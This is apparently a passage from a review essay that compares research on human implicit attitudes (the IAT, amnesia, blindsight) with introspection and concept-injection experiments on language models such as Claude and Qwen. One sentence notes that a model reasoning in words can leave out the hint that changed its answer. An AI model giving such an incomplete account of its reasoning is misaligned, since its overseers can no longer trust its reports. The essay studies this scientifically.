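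To represent a word such as "dust", Jack Lindsey recorded a model's activations just before it answered "Tell me about dust" and subtracted its average activations for other words. He then told the model that researchers might inject a thought into its network, added the "dust" vector to its activations and asked whether it noticed anything. An answer counted as a success only if it was coherent, named the right concept and reported the thought before using the word.

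Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best injection layer and strength. None of the production models claimed to detect a thought in 100 trials without an injection. Lindsey also asked unrelated questions whose answer was normally "no", and found that the injections did not simply make the model more inclined to say "yes".

In one failure, researchers injected the concept "ocean" and the model replied that it detected no injected thought, then added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." The concept affected its words even though it denied detecting one. Versions of the models with only pretraining detected injections no better than chance and often claimed to detect thoughts that nobody had injected, so this ability seems to depend on later training.

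Lindsey found that models also use earlier activations to judge whether they meant to say something. When he put the out-of-place word "bread" into Opus 4.1's reply and then asked about it, the model called the word an accident. When he also injected the "bread" vector into the activations before that word, the model accepted it as intentional.

### Noticing a change or noticing something unusual

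*Can LLMs Introspect?* raises two objections to tests of this kind. First, in some tests the correct answer can be recovered from the input alone, so a model needs no access to its own states. This is less of a problem for concept injection, because Lindsey's prompt stayed the same whichever word he injected. Second, models may detect only that something is unusual, not that their own state has changed.

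Some of Lindsey's results fit this second objection. Sufficiently strong random vectors, which represented no particular concept, made Opus 4.1 report an injected thought in 9 of 100 trials. The words it gave for them, such as "mirror" and "Pennsylvania", showed no pattern. The model can therefore detect an injection without identifying a concept. It may detect a disturbance, attribute it to an injected thought because the prompt has mentioned that possibility, and then generate a word to describe it.

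When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, injections raised the share of "yes" answers from 20% to 42%, but the model appeared to identify the concept in only two of the 50 replies. The explanation in the original prompt evidently helped a great deal. Lindsey also showed that models could copy a sentence correctly and name an unrelated concept he had injected while they read it. So they were not merely mistaking the injected concept for part of the text, although they could still have mistaken it for a thought of their own.

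The later work on the J-space helps to explain how a model identifies a concept. Gurnee and colleagues started Sonnet 4.5's reply with a claim that it had detected an injected thought. When they had injected nothing, the model was most likely to name "elephant", which the J-lens had already shown while the model was reading the instructions. When they injected a J-lens direction at that stage, the model named the injected concept in most trials. Injecting the non-J-space part of a concept rarely had this effect, even at several times the strength. A report that someone had injected "elephant" would have been false, but the model's choice of that word seems to have come from something in its activations.

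### Reportable concepts and beliefs

The J-space contains many things that the model doesn't believe in any ordinary sense. For example, "orange" appeared there when researchers told the model to think of fruit while it copied a sentence about a painting. Planned rhymes and concepts the model has been told to ignore also appear there. A single word also can't be true or false. If the lens shows "Eiffel", "Paris" and "not", those words don't show whether the model represents the tower or something else as not being in Paris. Researchers would still need to test how the model uses the claim.

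The J-space also contains associations. After Sonnet 4.5 read the single word "shark", the lens showed "whale", "submarine" and "ocean", although the text had mentioned none of them. Word-association tests measure this kind of link in people.

The J-space may, however, explain the link Stich suspected between being able to report a belief and being able to reason with it. If a model uses the same representation of "spider" to name the animal and to work out how many legs it has, then being able to report the concept would tend to go with being able to use it in many inferences, at least for that concept. Butlin and colleagues' doubts apply here too, since several separate mechanisms could produce the same pattern.

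Information outside the J-space needn't be a mere association either. The model accurately tracked the length of its lines and used it to decide where to break them, although no number appeared in the lens. When someone asked about the length, the same information entered the J-space. Whether a representation is in the J-space can therefore depend on what the model is doing, so we can't tell from that alone whether the model has a belief or an association.

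## Limits of the comparison with human cognition

The distinction between associations and beliefs comes from research on people, but psychologists still disagree about what indirect tests measure and whether people have two kinds of attitude. Researchers therefore have no established account of how associations and beliefs differ in humans to guide their search for the same difference in language models.

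### How well the Implicit Association Test works on people

A test of a lasting attitude should give similar results when the same people take it again. Greenwald and Lai (2020), in *Implicit Social Cognition*, combined 58 estimates for the Implicit Association Test (IAT) and found an average correlation of only 0.50 between people's scores on two occasions. Results from different parts of the test were much more consistent within a single sitting (0.80), so something affects a person's responses throughout one sitting but not the next. Greenwald and Lai consider the test reliable enough for studies of correlations, but not for judging an individual.

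IAT scores predict behaviour only weakly. Three meta-analyses put the average correlation at 0.274 in 2009, 0.140 in 2013 and 0.097 in 2018, the last of which means the scores account for less than 1% of the variation in behaviour. Greenwald and Lai warn that the effect is not necessarily shrinking, because the later reviews left out some topics with high correlations, and researchers may have published fewer failures to find a correlation in the early years. In the 2009 review, *Understanding and using the Implicit Association Test* (2009), questionnaires predicted behaviour somewhat better, with an average correlation of 0.361, although they did worse on socially sensitive subjects.

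Random error can't explain correlations this low. If the IAT has a reliability of 0.5 and a measure of behaviour has a reliability of, say, 0.7, the correlation between them could be as high as √(0.5 × 0.7), or about 0.59. So Andric's finding that models' association scores did not reliably predict their advice (a correlation of 0.22) is not a sign that models differ from people.

Part of a person's score on the Implicit Association Test does not reflect associations. *Predicting Behavior With Implicit Measures* (Meissner, Grigutsch and colleagues, 2019) describes a shortcut called *recoding*. When flowers share a key with pleasant words and insects share one with unpleasant words, a participant can ignore the categories and sort everything by whether it is pleasant. The shortcut fails when the pairings are reversed, so that part of the test takes longer. Recoding can use any shared feature,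 including familiarity or colour, and can produce a substantial score without any association between the categories. The Dutch participants who sorted Straattaal words by category seem to have used a similar shortcut in the word test that researchers give to models.

People may also have some awareness of what the test measures. Greenwald and Lai describe an experiment in which Hahn and colleagues explained the IAT to people and asked them to predict their results on five versions they had not yet taken. The predictions were fairly accurate. For this and other reasons, Greenwald and Lai use "implicit" to mean only "indirectly measured".

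Schimmack (2021), in *Invalid Claims About the Validity of Implicit Association Tests*, argues that there is no evidence that the IAT measures a separate implicit attitude. *Specificity and incremental predictive validity of implicit attitudes* reports a counterexample. White Americans took one IAT about race and another about hair, then said how much they supported a black woman who had sued a company for discriminating against her natural hairstyle. Each test helped predict their support, even after the researchers controlled for the other test and the participants' stated attitudes.

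### Changing the score without changing behaviour

If the associations behind IAT scores drive behaviour, changing them should change what people do. *A Meta-Analysis of Procedures to Change Implicit Measures* (Forscher, Lai and colleagues, 2019) combined 492 studies that had tried to change scores on indirect tests, with 87,418 participants in total. The successful methods typically changed scores by less than 0.3 standard deviations. They changed questionnaire answers less, and their effects on behaviour were generally trivial.

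Forscher and colleagues also tested whether changes in the scores explained the changes in behaviour, and found no evidence that they did. Procedures that made people feel threatened changed behaviour by 0.39 standard deviations but changed the scores by just 0.05. This comparison included only six such procedures.

This evidence is less conclusive than the number of participants suggests. Only about one sample in six included a measure of behaviour, and most studies tested people once, straight after a brief exercise. A small change in an unreliable score could easily go undetected by an equally unreliable measure of behaviour. Experiments on language models can provide stronger evidence because researchers can alter an activation directly and run the same test thousands of times without earlier runs affecting later ones.

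### Associations or propositions

Bertram Gawronski and Galen Bodenhausen think two processes produce people's evaluations. An *associative* process activates whatever a person has linked with a thing, whether or not she considers the link accurate. A *propositional* process checks the result against her other beliefs, and she may then reject it. On this account, indirect tests mainly reflect the first process, while questionnaires mainly reflect the second.

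Supporters of such accounts often cite *Of Two Minds* (2006), by Robert Rydell and colleagues. Participants read about the behaviour of a man called Bob while words flashed on the screen too briefly for them to notice. The words were unpleasant when Bob behaved well and pleasant when he behaved badly. Participants' ratings of Bob followed his behaviour, but their scores on the Implicit Association Test (IAT) followed the words. When the researchers reversed both the behaviour and the words, the ratings and scores reversed too. The two influences had apparently produced two separate attitudes to Bob. However, Tobias Heycke and colleagues repeated the experiment twice in 2018, and the IAT scores did not follow the flashed words either time.

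Jan De Houwer argues that people acquire even their automatic evaluations by forming propositions. An association only connects two things, while a proposition also specifies how they are related. In one experiment, he told participants that one neutral item would appear with pleasant things and another with unpleasant things. The participants showed an effect on the Implicit Association Test without having seen the pairings.

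The philosopher Eric Mandelbaum, who thinks that implicit biases are beliefs, relies on experiments such as one in which Pablo Briñol and colleagues gave people either strong or weak arguments for hiring more black professors. Both versions connected black professors with reasons in their favour, so if pairing alone changed people's biases, both should have worked about equally well. Yet among people who thought carefully about what they read, the strong arguments improved IAT scores more.

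Gawronski and Bodenhausen can accept both results because, in their theory, thinking through an argument or instruction also activates new associations. Defenders of propositional accounts find it harder to explain the failures of negation that Madva emphasises. Greenwald and Lai complain that most two-part theories are so broad that it is hard to find an experiment for which the theories predict different results.

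Psychology has no settled definition of "associative" that would justify calling a model's bias "merely associative". The fact that models learn by predicting the next word doesn't justify it either, because models trained on synthetic documents learn the same way and can often reason with the claims in those documents.

### Separate systems for memory and sight

Gawronski (2019) traces the IAT to research on memory, where the case for separate systems is stronger. The main evidence for separate memory systems is the *dissociation*, in which brain damage or an experiment affects one ability but not another.

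In the 1980s, Peter Graf, Larry Squire and George Mandler showed lists of words to patients with amnesia, then gave them the first three letters of each word. The patients did much worse than healthy people when told to use the letters to recall the list, but produced words from the list about as often as healthy people when told to write the first word that came to mind. Psychologists call the effect of earlier exposure on the second task *priming*.

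*Blindsight* is a similar finding about vision. Some people with damage to the main visual area of the brain say they see nothing in part of their visual field. Yet when persuaded to guess where a light is there, they can point to it far more often than they would by chance.

A single dissociation doesn't prove that there are two systems, since one damaged system might still manage the easier task. Psychologists therefore look for the reverse pattern as well. John Gabrieli and colleagues reported one in 1995, in a patient with damage to a different part of the brain who recognised words normally but showed no priming for words he had seen. The experiments that deleted the contents of a model's J-space lack this reverse case. The deletions ruined the model's answers to two-step questions and spared its judgements of grammar, but two-step questions may just be easier to disrupt. Finding damage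 that ruined the grammar judgements and spared the two-step answers would help test that explanation.

Psychologists define implicit memory by the absence of either awareness or dependence on the medial temporal lobe, the region damaged in many patients with amnesia. Reber (2013) points out a problem with each definition. It is very hard to prove that someone is unaware of something. The anatomical definition is precise, but it explains little about how implicit and explicit memory work.

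Healthy people can also be wrong about why they did something. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, describes a study in which shoppers chose the best of four pairs of stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. None mentioned the pair's position when asked for their reasons, and nearly all denied that it could have mattered.

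Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their choices with common theories about why people make them. Their evidence was that outsiders who had only heard the situation described often gave the same explanations. Song and colleagues reasoned similarly when they compared how well a model's answers predicted its own probabilities with how well they predicted those of a near-identical model.

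### Two requirements for claiming implicit knowledge

Do people in such experiments really lack the knowledge, or has someone asked them the wrong question? Shanks and St. John (1994), in *Characteristics of dissociable human learning systems*, set two requirements for anyone who claims that people know something implicitly:

- *Information*: the direct test must ask for the same information that produces the person's performance.
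- *Sensitivity*: the direct test must be able to detect that information as well as the indirect test does.

Experiments on artificial grammars often fail the first requirement. Participants study letter strings that follow hidden rules, and can then judge fairly well whether new strings follow the rules without being able to state them. But they may be judging by familiar pairs of letters, which they can often report. In that case, asking about the rules tests them on something they never learned. Shanks and St. John concluded that nobody had satisfactorily shown unconscious learning in any of the areas they reviewed.

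Ben Newell and David Shanks made a similar objection to the stockings experiment in 2014. Shoppers may have looked at the pairs from left to right and preferred each new pair as long as it seemed no worse than the last. They would then usually choose the rightmost pair, and could truthfully say that its position was not their reason.

Blindsight shows why sensitivity matters. A cautious patient may have a faint impression of a light but say "I see nothing" because the impression falls short of what he counts as seeing. When he has to guess, he can use the same impression. The very small Qwen model that answered "YES" to every question about logic had a similar problem with its threshold.

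#### A probe and a model's answer

In *Inside-Out*, a probe ranked "Volvo" above "BMW" and the model did not. This comparison comes closer than most to meeting the requirements. The probe and one of the direct measures both assessed whether a proposed answer was correct. The researchers also used the model's probabilities, which are more sensitive than a single printed answer.

In word-completion tests, patients with amnesia complete the words themselves, so whatever they retained must have affected their behaviour. In *Inside-Out*, a probe does the indirect task, and its success doesn't show that the information it finds affects anything the model does. The probe and the model's own answers also aren't equally sensitive measures of what the model knows, because only the probe learned from labelled examples. A fairer test would train the model on correct answers too, as Liu and colleagues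 did with GPT2-XL.

#### A word test and a direct question

Bai and colleagues gave GPT-4 two tasks that require different information. GPT-4 can pair "white" with pleasant words just by knowing which words people tend to put together, while the question about two unemployed people calls for a judgment about who is to blame. A direct question that matched the word test would be "Which of these words do people more often associate with 'white'?", and GPT-4 might well answer it in line with its pairings.

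The direct question was also less sensitive, because a slight preference could go undetected if GPT-4 declined to answer. Researchers could offer the same options in both tasks and compare the probabilities. Oldenhof and colleagues came closer to meeting the information requirement by asking about the link between Straattaal and migration in both tests.

Until these requirements are met, the gap between the measures can't count as evidence that a model has two states, though the model may still have them.

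### What differs when the subject is a language model

Time pressure and distraction are central to the human evidence. Many dual-process theories predict that people rely more on automatic responses when they must answer quickly or are busy with another task, such as remembering a long number. An ordinary model doesn't become slower or more distracted when a pairing is unfamiliar. A test that uses only prompts may therefore show that an association exists, but it can't show that the association is automatic. Deleting the contents of the J-space is perhaps the closest thing to distracting a model, and Dehaene and Naccache saw something like a loss of control in one such experiment.

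Developers also deliberately change a model's direct answers. People guard their answers too, and some of the meta-analyses found that direct and indirect measures agree less on socially sensitive subjects. But someone who hides a prejudice on a questionnaire has a reason to do so at that moment, whereas a model may have been trained to reply politely without any such reason. Researchers therefore can't assume that a model's denial is either sincere or a cover-up. They can at least see what assistant training changed by comparing the model with its version from before that training, as Sun and colleagues did.

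Unlike a person taking the IAT, a model can answer as almost anyone. Oldenhof and colleagues told their models to respond either as someone who uses Straattaal or as someone who doesn't. The models' ratings of Straattaal relative to standard Dutch differed by an average of 68 points between the two roles. Among the human participants, real users and non-users differed by only about 21 points on the same measure. When told to answer as users, the models even preferred Straattaal to standard Dutch. A score from one prompt may therefore reflect the character the model is playing, so researchers can't assume that it describes the model in general.

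Reliability also means something different for a model than for a person. Repeating a prompt at a temperature near zero produces almost the same answer each time, which means very little in a model, although such consistency would be remarkable in a person. The closest equivalent to retesting a person is probably to change the wording, the names and the assigned character, and check whether the score stays the same.

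Another difficulty is that models have probably been trained on text about the tests. Greenwald and Lai found 1,483 articles on implicit social cognition from 2003 to 2018 in a single database, and many such articles describe the tests and people's usual results. A model trained on such text could reproduce the human pattern without having anything like a human attitude, so a close match with human results is weak evidence of a shared mechanism. Researchers can reduce this problem by training a new association into a model, as Plunkett and colleagues did with Macbeth's taste in condos, because no article describes the expected result.

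### Quick answers, written reasoning and the two systems

Many psychologists divide thinking into two systems. *Evidence for Multiple Kinds of Belief in Theory of Mind* (Vesga, Van Leeuwen and Lombrozo, 2025) summarises the usual description, in which System 1 tends to be fast, automatic and emotional, while System 2 is slower, more controlled and more logical. One could compare a model's immediate answer to System 1 and its written reasoning to System 2. Claude made fewer stereotyped word pairings when it could reason first, which seems to fit this comparison.

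Much of the other evidence doesn't fit a comparison that treats a model's immediate answers as association and its written reasoning as deliberation. Opus 4.5 worked through (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 step by step without writing the steps down, so an immediate answer can involve more than a learned association. Gemini 2.5 Flash recalled more facts even when its "reasoning" was one repeated sentence with nothing in it to consider, so writing before answering doesn't guarantee deliberation. When a model does reason in words, it can also leave out the hint that changed its answer.

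Even in people, response speed is an unreliable sign of the kind of thinking behind an answer. Vesga and colleagues note that a slow response can come from System 1 and an unusually fast one from System 2. Comparing a model's answers with and without reasoning is still a useful experiment, but the amount of text before an answer doesn't show what kind of process produced it.

Vesga and colleagues studied a different division between beliefs. Suppose Jane believes that a Republican will win the next election because of her research into American politics, and Jack believes it because it expresses his loyalty to his group. In three studies with 1,843 American adults, participants treated beliefs like Jane's and Jack's as different kinds, even when the content and degree of certainty were the same. These studies examined how people think about other minds, so they are only indirect evidence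 that two kinds of belief exist.

If an assistant rejects a stereotype because training rewarded such replies, its answer might be more like Jack's belief than Jane's. The gap between its words and its choices would then be between a statement that serves a social purpose and a state that guides decisions. That state could just as easily be a belief as an association.

### Questions to ask of both people and models

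Researchers can ask some questions about both people and models without assuming that the two work in the same way. They can ask whether a person or a model can report a piece of information (access), combine it with something new (inference), and set it aside when it is irrelevant (control). Each of these questions has its own experiments.

Researchers have tested *access* in both people and language models by comparing a report with a separate measure of the same thing. Hahn's participants predicted their own IAT results, and Qwen3-32B reported how much weight it gave to a hotel's price and noise. Researchers can also test *inference* in both. Briñol's participants responded to the strength of an argument, and a model can use the Eiffel Tower's location to infer which box holds a key.

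*Control* has had less attention in models. Greenwald and Lai report that most people can fake an IAT result if told to slow down in one part of the test, but few discover this themselves. There is no evidence that people can fake a result by speeding up, so their control over their responses is only partial. Researchers could measure something similar in a model by telling it to ignore a patient's gender identity and checking whether its choice of who gets an appointment changes as much as its explanation does.

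Calling all three of the following failures a conflict between an association and a belief would hide what went wrong in each. Someone whose alief makes her afraid on a glass walkway can report her fear and reason about it, but can't make it stop. The early Qwen checkpoint used its preferences to choose hotels but could not report them accurately. After an edit, GPT-J could generate text placing the Eiffel Tower in Rome and still list it among the sights of Paris.
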